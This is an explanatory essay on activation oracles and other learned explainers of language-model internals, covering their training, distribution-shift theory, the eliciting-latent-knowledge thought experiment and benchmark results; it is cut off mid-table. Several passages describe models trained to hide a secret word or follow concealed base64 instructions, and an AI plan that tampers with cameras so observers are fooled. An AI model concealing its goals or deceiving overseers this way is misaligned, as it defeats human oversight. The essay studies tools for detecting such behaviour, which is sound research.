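# Learned explainers of AI internals under distribution shift

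## How explainers are trained, and what can differ when they are used

A learned explainer is a language model that takes in the internal states of another model, the target model, and describes in ordinary words what those states contain. Researchers build one by collecting states they already know something about, pairing each state with a question and a correct answer, and training a language model on the pairs. They mostly want to use it on states for which nobody has an answer, for instance to find out whether a model is concealing something or why it is about to abandon a line of reasoning. A difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Researchers don't yet know how far an explainer can be trusted under such a shift.

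The problem can arise even with simple arithmetic. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave arithmetic problems to a Qwen3 model, one of Alibaba's open-weight language models, and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. They passed the model's internal states from before the answer appeared to a type of explainer called an activation oracle, and asked it what the answer would be. This oracle had been trained mostly to predict the words around a given point in web pages and chat logs. It returned "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They note that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates but been hidden by a constant bias, which they did not test for.

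This failure is much easier to notice than to explain. The target model may not have computed the number by the layer the states came from, or it may have represented the number in a form unlike anything in the oracle's training. To see what would distinguish these possibilities, one has to know what the explainer receives as input and how it was trained.

### What an explainer reads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it carries a long list of numbers, about 4,000 of them in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. An activation is that list at one layer and one position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

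$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below. $\mathrm{Attn}$, the attention part, moves information between token positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ transforms each position separately. Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, so an activation halfway up the stack is the token's starting vector plus everything the first half of the layers added. That sum combines traces of the nearby text, recalled facts and information for predicting the next word.

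Reading such a sum number by number reveals little, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for directions in the space of activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction for one property, such as whether a statement is true, using labelled examples of that property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It needs no labels to find the features, but someone still has to work out what each one means, and one public collection for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 per layer. An explainer would let researchers ask questions in English instead.

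### The general training objective

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put the recipe in a general form. Take a target model $\mathcal{M}$ and a question $q$ about it. Some procedure $T$, which is no part of the explainer, supplies the answer $E = T(\mathcal{M}, q)$. The explainer $\mathcal{E}$ then learns to give that answer by minimising

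$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(E = T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\big)\right]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, which is also used to train language models to predict text. The penalty for a question is near zero if the explainer gave high probability to the answer from $T$, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over questions.

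Any procedure that yields an answer can serve as $T$, and Li and colleagues tried three. The first answers questions of the form "which inputs activate this direction?" by searching for the best description. Another language model simulates where the direction would be active if a candidate description were correct, and $T$ picks the description whose simulated pattern correlates best with the real one. (For the SAE features they trained on, they took ready-made descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue.) The second procedure is an experiment on the target model called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is the capital of", swaps in an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and records whether the output changes, say from France to Italy. The third procedure deletes part of the prompt, such as a hint attached to a multiple-choice question, and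 records whether the model's answer changes.

The explainer therefore learns to imitate $T$, mistakes included. The catalogue's labels do contain mistakes: when Li and colleagues scored them with the simulator they got 43.3 out of 100, slightly below the 45.6 of their best trained explainer, and they put this down to noise in the labels. More important for the present question, the average in the loss covers only questions for which somebody has run $T$. The explainer will produce fluent text for any other question too, but nothing in its training has ever checked that text. (The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, does without $T$: one model describes the activation and a second rebuilds it from the description.)

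Researchers were putting activations into language models and asking about them before they trained models to answer. SelfIE and Patchscopes, both from 2024, insert an activation into a model not trained for this task and prompt the model to describe it. In the versions that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared, SelfIE copies the activation into five consecutive placeholder positions and Patchscopes copies it into one. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt then fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about activations in *LatentQA* (2024).

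### The activation oracle recipe

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended LatentQA from one narrow set of questions to a broad mixture in *Activation Oracles*. Each oracle begins as a copy of its target model. The targets were three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.3-70B) and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. For the open models, they left the original weights unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that can be switched off. With the adapter off, the network is the target model again, so the same copy can produce the activations and be trained to explain them. Training took about ten hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B.

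The training set has about a million examples, which the appendix of the paper breaks down as follows.

| Task | Examples | Text behind the activations | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the tokens before or after the activations | 600,000 | Half web pages, half chat logs | The text itself |
| Answer a yes/no question about the text | 336,000 | Seven existing datasets, 48,000 examples from each | The datasets' labels |
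| Answer a question about the assistant's instructions | 64,000 | Synthetic conversations from LatentQA | A model that can read the instructions |

The forum post by Jakkli and colleagues gives a different breakdown that includes 300,000 examples about system prompts (the instructions that set up an assistant before a conversation). The appendix does not list a set of examples like this.

For the prediction task, half of the examples supply a single activation and half supply a run of consecutive ones. The oracle predicts between 1 and 50 tokens (1 to 20 according to the main text), which never overlap with the tokens that the activations came from. The yes/no questions cover topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. Two thirds of them supply only one activation, from near the end of the text, because an oracle given the full run could often recover the wording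 and answer from that. The questions about instructions concern conversations in which the system prompt tells the assistant, for example, to talk like a pirate or follow a constraint. A typical question is "What is the assistant's tone?"

Every answer in the table is a fact about some text: its next words, its properties, or the instructions it contains. None of the million answers came from experiments on the target model's computation, such as the activation patching Li and colleagues used. The oracle may well learn to read computed content anyway, since predicting the next words can require it. But it could also do well by recovering the nearby text and answering from that, a shortcut known as text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the arithmetic study, attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to this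 shortcut.

The activations come from three depths, one third of the examples each: 25%, 50% and 75% of the way up the target model. The oracle's prompt states the layer number, then contains one placeholder token (a question mark) per activation, then the question in plain English. The oracle begins to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer, the activations go in. If $h$ is the oracle's own residual-stream vector at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation from the target model that belongs there, the new vector is

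$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. The fraction shrinks or stretches $v$ to length one, and the factor in front then gives it the length of the vector already in place. The rest of the oracle runs as normal, and training adjusts the adapter so that the correct answer becomes more probable.

The authors chose addition after trying LatentQA's replacement method. When they replaced the vector at this layer, the vectors at the placeholder positions grew to 100,000 times their normal length during training. Matching the lengths also removes the need to calibrate each source by hand, since vectors from different places vary widely in length.

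The formula discards the injected vector's original length. If the placeholder vector has length 10, the formula adds $(6, 8)$ both for the activation $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and for $(30, 40)$, which has length 50, so the oracle cannot tell them apart. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 replaces the placeholder vector instead of adding to it, but it first rescales the activation to a fixed length, so it loses the same information. Most of an ordinary activation's content is probably in its direction, so this loss may matter little. But when the vector is the difference between two activations, its length measures how much changed, and the oracle receives a tiny difference at the same strength as a huge one.

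*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) later varied how strongly the activation is injected. Stronger injection improved overall results only marginally, but it raised the score on a hallucination test from 79% to 85% (a higher score means fewer invented details). So the oracle is somewhat sensitive to the size of the injected activation, even though that size no longer carries information about the target model.

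### What can differ in use

Karvonen and colleagues encountered a small distribution shift while assembling their data. If they always took the activation for a yes/no question from the same position, such as the last token before the end of the text, the oracle generalised poorly, so they varied the position. This was easy to fix because they could list the positions in a text and sample from them, but most other differences between training and use are harder to sample.

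The kind of vector can differ between training and use. Li and colleagues trained their feature explainers only on SAE features, then tried them on whole activations and on differences between the activations of paired sentences, like the ones about Paris and Rome. A feature is one direction that ideally has one meaning, whereas an activation is a sum of many directions, and an explainer trained only on features has not been trained to select which of many contents to mention. Subtracting one activation from another cancels out whatever the sentences have in common. Karvonen and colleagues likewise gave their oracle a type of vector that was absent from its training, the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same prompt. Discarding the vector's length does the most harm here, because the oracle's input then doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the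 activation a lot or hardly at all.

The text that produces the activations can also differ. People wrote the web pages in the training data, whereas the activations to be explained usually arise while a model is writing its own reasoning. Bauer and colleagues argue that this changes what the prediction task teaches. An oracle needs little more than the earlier words to guess how a web page continues, but a continuation written by the target model depends on what that model was computing. The argument sounds right, though the measured effect was modest. Replacing web text with the target model's own reasoning raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.274, after a correction for guessing.

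Results are more mixed when the depth of the layer changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on yes/no questions using activations from 33% and 66% of the way through the network, depths not used in training, and performance remained good. It was much worse at 0% and 10%. They suggest that early layers hold less of the relevant information and that the oracle had not been trained on such layers, but this test cannot separate the two explanations. Training on a layer does not guarantee good results there either. The training included activations from 75% depth, yet on models with hidden secrets these gave worse results than activations from 50%.

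The target model's weights can also differ. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT that had been further trained to play the word game Taboo, in which the model gives hints towards a secret word but never says it. The oracle had learned from the original Gemma and got no additional training on the copies. Fine-tuning of this sort changes a model only a little, so most of the information in the copies' activations should be familiar to the oracle. But the fine-tuning added the secret word, which is not guaranteed to lie along directions the oracle has learned to read.

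The question can also be new, which is easy to overlook because asking a new question takes no effort. A linear probe can only answer the question it was built for, while an oracle accepts any question a user types. Its training questions are about tone, tense or sentiment, but a user may ask "What is the secret word in this text?" or, as Jakkli and colleagues did, "Is the model biasing its answer?". The oracle will usually give some answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that they did not train it to express uncertainty and that it frequently answers even when its confidence is low.

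In practice, these differences occur together. The Taboo test changes both the target model's weights and the question, and the arithmetic test changes the text, the question and possibly the computation. You therefore can't tell from a bad result on either test which change caused it, or conclude from a good result that all the changes are harmless.

The computation is the last thing that can change, and the hardest to deal with. Another test by Karvonen and colleagues uses a version of Llama-3.3-70B that was further trained to decode instructions written in base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols, and to follow them without revealing them. The decoded instruction is presumably present in the activations at some point between the coded string and the reply. One participant in the forum discussion of *Activation Oracles* describes the decoding as a skill that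 this model had learned, while another reports that Qwen3-32B can decode the same instructions almost perfectly. So whether a computation is new may depend on the model.

With the other kinds of shift, researchers can usually reuse the old answers. A negative film review is still negative whether the activation comes from layer 5 or layer 25, and whether the original model or a fine-tuned copy processes it, so a researcher can rerun the labelled texts in the new setting and count the errors. Explanations of a new kind of vector can sometimes be checked too, because the simulator of Li and colleagues can score a proposed description of any direction, whether or not it is a catalogued feature. When the model performs a new computation, the old answers no longer apply. The state may encode something for which no training answer existed, and researchers then have to establish what it encodes,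 either by experiment or by constructing a case in which they know the content in advance.

Sometimes the correct answer is easy to get. In the arithmetic case, one could let the target model finish and read off its number, so a training set of such pairs would take little effort to build. With base64, whoever encoded the instruction knows what it says. Getting the answer is hardest when the content appears in neither the input nor the output, as with an intermediate step or an unstated aim. Barez and colleagues point out that networks may also rely on concepts for which people have no natural description. For such a concept, the procedure $T$ in the training objective has no ready answer to return, regardless of how much effort goes into it.

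A correct answer can also mislead. In its summary of the oracle work, Anthropic, which employs several of the authors, gives the example of a target model that has picked up various clues about a user but never concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict demographics might put the clues together by itself and answer "Irish". That answer would be true of the user but would misreport what the target model believes. Training on answers about text doesn't discourage this error, because it would mark "Irish" as correct whether or not the target model had reached that conclusion.

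## What theory says about explaining states unlike the training data

The states to be explained can change between an explainer's training and its use, and so can the right answer for a given state. Tian (2024, *Lecture 2*, slides for a Columbia University course) calls the first change covariate shift and the second posterior drift.

Suppose an explainer is trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews from a target model's activations, then used on the same model's activations for restaurant reviews. This is covariate shift. The activations differ, but a rule that identifies sentiment correctly in one set should also work in the other. Training on more varied reviews would help, and the new reviews are as easy to label as the old ones.

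Posterior drift is harder to deal with, because the same activation and question now call for a different answer. Fine-tuning could cause it by giving an old direction a new use. For example, a direction in Gemma might represent that the text mentions gold, while a copy trained to play Taboo uses it to store the secret word "gold". An explainer trained on the original Gemma would then wrongly report that the text mentions gold. Drift can also occur when the investigator wants to know something other than what the training labels describe. In Anthropic's example of the Irish user, the labels describe the user, but the investigator is asking about the model. Training on more examples labelled by the old rule would reinforce the error.

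Without labels for the new states, it can be impossible to tell which kind of change has happened. If the new states look nothing like the old ones, the old labels don't constrain the right answers for the new states, because two rules that agree on every old state can disagree on every new one.

### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much one can promise about a classifier on new data. Their classifier $h$ gives yes/no answers, so the theory fits an explainer that answers yes/no questions, and free text would need a graded measure of error. Each setting has a distribution $D$ over inputs and a function $f$ that gives the right answer for each input. The error $\epsilon(h)$ is the probability that $h$ gets a random input wrong. Their first result is

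$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + d_1(D_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{new}}) + \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{new}}|,\; \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{new}}}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{new}}|\Big\}$$

Covariate shift enters through $d_1$, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that a set of inputs has in training and in use. Posterior drift enters through the last term, which is the average disagreement between the old and new right answers, taken over either the training inputs or the inputs seen in use, whichever gives the smaller value.

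If no new state could have occurred in training, $d_1$ takes its largest value, 2. The bound then limits the error to 2 or more, which is no information at all, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues were dissatisfied with $d_1$ for two further reasons. Nobody can estimate it accurately from samples, and it counts differences between the two sets of inputs that no classifier under consideration could ever trip over. They therefore proved a second bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

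$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that training could produce. The distance term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, is the largest gap, over all pairs of these classifiers, between how often the two disagree on the training inputs and how often they disagree on the new inputs. It lies between 0 and 1. The square root allows for error in estimating this distance from $m'$ unlabelled samples of each kind of input, and $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is good at both, and training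 on the old data cannot be expected to work.

Measuring the distance requires no labels. This makes the bound attractive for explainers, because anyone who can run the target model can collect as many unlabelled activations as they like. The distance can be approximated by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the distance. Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the new domain, and found that the approximate distance correlated well with how badly a classifier trained on one kind of product did on another.

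Even there, though, the bound was of little use as a guarantee. For classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound guaranteed less than coin-flipping would achieve. The sampling term is even larger, at about 9.7 for their $d$ of 1,601, with 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$. Enough unlabelled data would shrink that term, but not the true distance.

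Explainers are much more flexible than those classifiers, which makes the distance larger. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains one classifier that outputs "yes" for every new state and "no" for every old one, and another that always outputs "no". These two agree on every old state and disagree on every new one, so the distance term is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A language model can probably learn to separate old states from new ones for many of the shifts that matter, such as the shift from whole activations to differences between them.

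The last term, $\lambda$, is a problem even when the states are close. Estimating it requires labels for the new data, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those would have no need to adapt an old classifier. They could argue that $\lambda$ was negligible for product reviews, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. It's harder to argue this for a computation that nobody has labelled before. An explainer may still work on distant states, because the error can be small even when its upper bound is large, but the theory can't be used to predict whether it will.

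### Two reporters with the same training score

A low training error can also be misleading, however large the sample. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to train a model to report what it knows when its trainers can't check the answer. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in the camera's view and a plan, and outputs the video the camera will record. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must represent the swap or the tampering in some form.

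The trainers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which a person who sees the video and the plan can be confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words.
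- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

An explainer trained to answer questions about a model's internal state could learn to be a translator, which reports what that state represents, or a simulator, which reports what a person would believe. If the training labels are all correct, both give the same answer on every training case, so they have the same loss. When a plan for guarding a diamond involves tampering too subtle for any person to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the labels contain mistakes that people make systematically, the simulator does better in training because it copies the mistakes.

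Explainers closely parallel this setup, with the target model as the predictor and the explainer as the reporter. An explainer that recovers the nearby text and then outputs what a labeller would conclude from it is a simple human simulator. However, the reporter can draw on the predictor's whole computation, whereas an activation oracle often gets a single activation, from which the text may be hard to recover. This makes simulation harder, but it also makes translation harder if the computed content is at another position.

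Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then write the label. If a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, and the translator gets it right. But a reporter that simulates an unusually careful person, who checks all hundred, also gets it right, and that reporter still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands. Similarly, labels from an experiment on the target model rule out explainers that fail on the kind of state tested, but not those that fail only on untested kinds.

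The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, discusses favouring the translator without labels by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The idea relies on a human simulator ignoring most of what the predictor represents. However, a bad reporter can earn the reward by using the state as a random seed to pick among the stories that a human would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary a lot without conveying any of what the predictor represents.

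Christiano and colleagues show that a perfect score on checkable cases can't distinguish the two reporters, but they don't estimate how likely training is to go wrong, so their argument can't settle how worried to be about present explainers. They look for a method that works in the worst case, and they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, without claiming that such situations are common. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, and they find it plausible at first sight that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the predictor already understands.

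### A worked example with two readers

An example with invented numbers shows what labels can and can't do. Suppose an activation encodes two answers to a yes/no question, one suggested by the nearby text and one computed by the model. The two answers agree in 980 of 1,000 training cases. One possible explainer, the text reader, always gives the answer the text suggests. Another, the computation reader, always gives the computed answer, which is the one the investigator wants.

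| Cases and labels | Text reader | Computation reader |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases, true labels | 98% | 100% |
| Training cases, labels written from the text | 100% | 98% |
| New states where the two answers agree half of the time, true labels | 50% | 100% |

With true labels, training selects the computation reader, although only 20 cases in the whole set favour it. If someone who sees only the text writes the labels, the two readers' scores swap and training selects the wrong one. That reader's accuracy on the new states is 50%, the same as chance.

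A few bad labels can cause this. If 11 of the 20 disputed cases are labelled with the text's answer, the text reader matches 991 labels and the computation reader matches 989. The wrong reader then scores higher even though 98.9% of the labels are correct. The same number of mistakes scattered at random over the 1,000 cases would do little harm, since nearly all of them would lower both readers' scores equally.

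If these two readers are the only candidates and the samples are large enough to ignore the square root, the second bound of Ben-David and colleagues can be calculated exactly. The readers disagree on 2% of the training states and 50% of the new states, so the distance term is 0.48. With true labels, the text reader's training error is 0.02, and $\lambda$ is 0 because the computation reader makes no mistakes anywhere. The bound for the text reader is 0.50, which equals its error on the new states. The bound for the computation reader is 0.48, even though its error there is 0. A large distance is therefore a reason to check an explainer, but it can't replace the check.

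Correct labels for seven of the new states would very likely be enough to tell the two readers apart. The readers have an even chance of differing on each state, so the probability that they agree on all seven is $0.5^7$, or about 0.8%.

This works only because the states are new. On states like those in training, where the readers differ 2% of the time, seven labels would fail to separate them in 87% of attempts, and it would take 228 labels to bring the failure rate below 1%. The labels also have to come from something other than the text, because labels written from the text would give the text reader a perfect score despite its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues describe another use for a small set of cases on which the two reporters disagree. One could keep these cases out of training, find the training examples that most influence the answers to them, and relabel or discard those examples.

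### Labels for checking and labels for training

The seven labels in the example are checking labels, which test an existing explainer. Theory suggests that covering a new kind of state takes far more training labels, which an explainer learns from.

The reason is that the number of labels needed to check a fixed explainer doesn't depend on how complicated it is. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Ben-David and colleagues use in their proofs, the probability that the measured error over $n$ independent cases is off by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. So 185 labels are enough to measure an explainer's accuracy to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, whether it has a thousand parameters or a hundred billion. Training, however, selects one explainer from all those it could produce. If that set is flexible, some candidates will fit a small number of labels by luck, so the guarantees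 require a number of labels that grows with $d$.

For the review classifiers, with $d = 1{,}601$ and a total divergence of 0.715 between old and new data, Ben-David and colleagues calculate a threshold of about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain. Above that threshold, their bound is lowest when training uses only the new labels, however much old data there is. Fewer labels can still help when combined with old data, so the threshold isn't a minimum. It also doesn't carry over directly to explainers, which are much more flexible but start from a pretrained model that has already learned a great deal. It does illustrate that replacing even a linear classifier can take thousands of new labels.

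If the check fails, the researcher is left with an explainer that doesn't work. In the worked example, the researcher can switch to the computation reader because it is already available. In practice, someone would have to train it first.

The example also assumes that there are only two candidate explainers and that the checking labels contain no errors, neither of which holds in real cases. Real explainers may rely on the text for some topics and the computation for others, or interpret a new computation correctly only most of the time. An explainer that is wrong on 10% of the new states would pass a test of seven labels 48% of the time. If each checking label has a 10% chance of being wrong, even a perfect explainer would match all seven only 48% of the time, so a single mismatch would be no reason to reject it. A handful of labels can therefore expose an explainer that merely follows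 the text, but more are needed to show that an explainer is reliable.

### Why explainers might generalise anyway

The strongest reason for optimism is that an explainer such as an activation oracle starts as a copy of its target model. When the target model computes something and uses it later, its later layers have to read the result from the residual stream, and the oracle has copies of those layers. The oracle may only have to learn to put into words what it can already use. If so, that ability could extend to states its training never covered.

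The privileged access hypothesis, as Li and colleagues call it, is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of the field. Explainers more similar to the target model tended to explain it better, which gives the hypothesis some support. However, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the descriptions these methods produce convey any privileged knowledge of the target model's workings.

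Penalising computation during training might also favour translation over human simulation, because a human simulator has to carry out a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while a translator can look up a result that the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues find this more hopeful than their other proposals, but note that simulation still takes little computation if the training questions are easy. For an explainer, that suggests training on questions whose answers take a lot of work to derive from the text but are already present in the activation, such as the results of long calculations.

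But shared weights also help the wrong reader. The target model learned to predict human writing, so it contains a good model of what a person would conclude from a text, and its copy inherits that model. Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that a reporter trained together with the predictor will reuse the predictor's model of people, and they are sceptical that sharing makes the problem easier. They even warn against relying on shared parameters to speed up learning, because this could bias training towards imitating humans. The argument for transfer therefore holds only if sharing helps the computation reader more than the wrong one.

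The copy is also imperfect in the cases of most interest. If fine-tuning taught the target model a new skill, the oracle's layers come from before the change and may never have learned to use the result. Even an oracle that can use a result may still be unable to name it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that represents what is at each point in space but has no separate entry for where the diamond is. To translate, a reporter would have to search through all the points. The translation may grow more complex as the predictor does, while the human's way of reasoning stays the same size, so a general preference for simple solutions could favour the simulator.

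The other argument for transfer is that varied training discourages shortcuts. An explainer could learn a separate trick for each of a few tasks, but with many tasks it may be easier to learn one general way of reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles generalise far beyond the training distribution, and improve with more data and more diverse data. Ben-David and colleagues' results give this argument some theoretical support. With several sources of training data, their bound is much tighter if some mixture of the sources resembles the new data better than any single source does.

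More varied training data helps if it adds tasks on which the text and the computation give different answers and the label follows the computation. If the training set in the worked example grows to 2,000 cases of the same kind, the readers' scores stay at 98% and 100%, and the labels still determine which reader gets which score. Adding a hundred new topics also changes nothing if all the labels are based on the text. The useful tasks are scarce because researchers need ground truth for each one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that supervised explainers therefore have to rely more on generalisation. A new computation may also not resemble any mixture of the old ones.

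Theory therefore doesn't determine which reader a real training run will produce. In the worked example, the outcome depended on 20 cases out of 1,000 and on who labelled them. Finding the corresponding cases in a real training set would require knowing what the target model computed in each, which is the information an explainer is meant to supply.

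## Experiments that hold out a kind of vector or change the explainer

An explainer's behavior on unfamiliar states can't be predicted from theory, but experiments can measure it if the explainer's answers can be scored. Li and colleagues ran such an experiment with explainers that describe vectors. They trained the explainers only on SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, so the training data included no whole activations or differences between activations. They also trained several different models to explain the same target, so the experiment measures how much the choice of explainer matters.

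### Training on features, testing on other vectors

Each training example pairs a feature with its description from the Neuronpedia catalogue. The explainer's prompt is a question about what the feature's vector means, with the vector itself in place of a word. The explainers were Llama-3.1-8B, which is also the target, three other Llama models and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B needed a projection, a matrix that converts the target's vectors to the explainer's length, because its own vectors have 8,192 numbers and the target's have 4,096. Qwen3-8B also got a projection, although its vectors are as long as the target's.

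There were three sets of test vectors:

- 1,550 SAE features held out of the training data, 50 from each layer that the catalogue covers
- whole activations from web pages
- differences between the activations of paired sentences, such as the ones about Paris and Rome

No catalogue lists correct descriptions for whole activations or differences, so the score has to work without them. Li and colleagues therefore used their simulator, the language model that predicts from a description where a vector will be active. For a vector $v$ and a text $x$, the true pattern is the dot product of $v$ with the activation $h_t(x)$ at each token $t$. The simulator sees only the text and the description $E$, and it predicts a pattern $\hat a(x,t,E)$. The score is the correlation between the two patterns, averaged over texts and multiplied by 100:

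$$\text{score}(E) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h_t(x), v\rangle,\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big]$$

Suppose a vector's true pattern on "We flew from Tokyo to Paris" is (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 3). Given the description "city names", the simulator might predict (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which has a correlation of 0.99 with the true pattern. Given "travel", it might also predict 1 for "flew", and the correlation would fall to 0.70. A description that is roughly right but too broad therefore scores lower.

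Li and colleagues compared the trained explainers with two simpler methods. The first, nearest neighbour, finds the training feature that has the largest dot product with the new vector and returns that feature's label, so it shows what memorising the training set would achieve. The second, SelfIE, needs no training. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B at five injection strengths and kept the best-scoring result, so its score is an upper limit.

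| Explainer | Held-out SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model as the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Catalogue labels | 43.3 | – | – |

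The four trained explainers are within six points of each other on held-out features but up to 37 points apart on whole activations. The clearest case is Llama-3.1-70B with the pre-trained projection, which ties with the target's own copy on features but trails it by 16 points on whole activations. Researchers usually test only on held-out features, which would have given them no reason to prefer either of these two explainers.

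The simpler methods, including looking up the nearest label, do worse than every trained explainer on features. Qwen3-8B and both versions of Llama-3.1-70B were trained on thousands of correct answers about features, but both simpler methods beat them on whole activations, a kind of vector that was not in their training.

The trained explainers rank in nearly the same order in all three columns. Li and colleagues also had a language model compare each description of a held-out feature with the catalogue's label. The explainers rank in the same order on that score as they do on whole activations: 76.2 for the target's copy, 74.1 for Llama-3.1-70B with the pre-trained projection, 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 63.9 for Llama-3.1-70B with the random projection. Results on held-out features therefore indicated which explainer was better, but gave little idea of how badly the others would do elsewhere.

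### Reading the scores

A lower score in one column than in another doesn't by itself show that the explainer failed, because the best achievable score differs between columns. Llama-3.1-8B scores higher on whole activations than on features, but it never trained on whole activations and is unlikely to be better at describing them. A feature is inactive on most tokens, whereas the dot product with a whole activation varies throughout the text, so the patterns to be predicted are quite different. A difference between two activations may also contain several changes that no short description covers. The drop from 49.7 to 32.0 could therefore come from the explainer, the vectors, or both.

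Comparisons within a column are safer. Qwen3-8B gets 90% of the target copy's score on features, 42% on whole activations and 38% on differences. However, nobody knows the best attainable score for the last two, so the copy's own descriptions could also fall far short of it. The simulator that grades the descriptions adds further doubt, because Li and colleagues trained it on SAE labels and whole activations are outside its training data as well.

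The explainer scores slightly higher than the catalogue labels it learned from. This can happen when the labels' errors are scattered, because the explainer learns what thousands of examples have in common and individual errors largely cancel out. It would still reproduce consistent errors in the labels.

Noisy labels also make an explainer look worse than it is. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the language-model judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the cases to faulty catalogue labels, 11% to the judge and 18% to features too rarely active to characterise, which leaves about 27% as the explainer's own errors. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its catalogue label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. A researcher who tests an explainer on a new kind of vector with only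 a few dozen labels of this quality could reject a good explainer.

### Why a match between the two models helps

Li and colleagues attribute the gaps between explainers to how closely each explainer's activations resemble the target's. They ran the models on the same texts and measured how similar their activations were at matching positions.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Score on whole activations |
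|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 33.8 |
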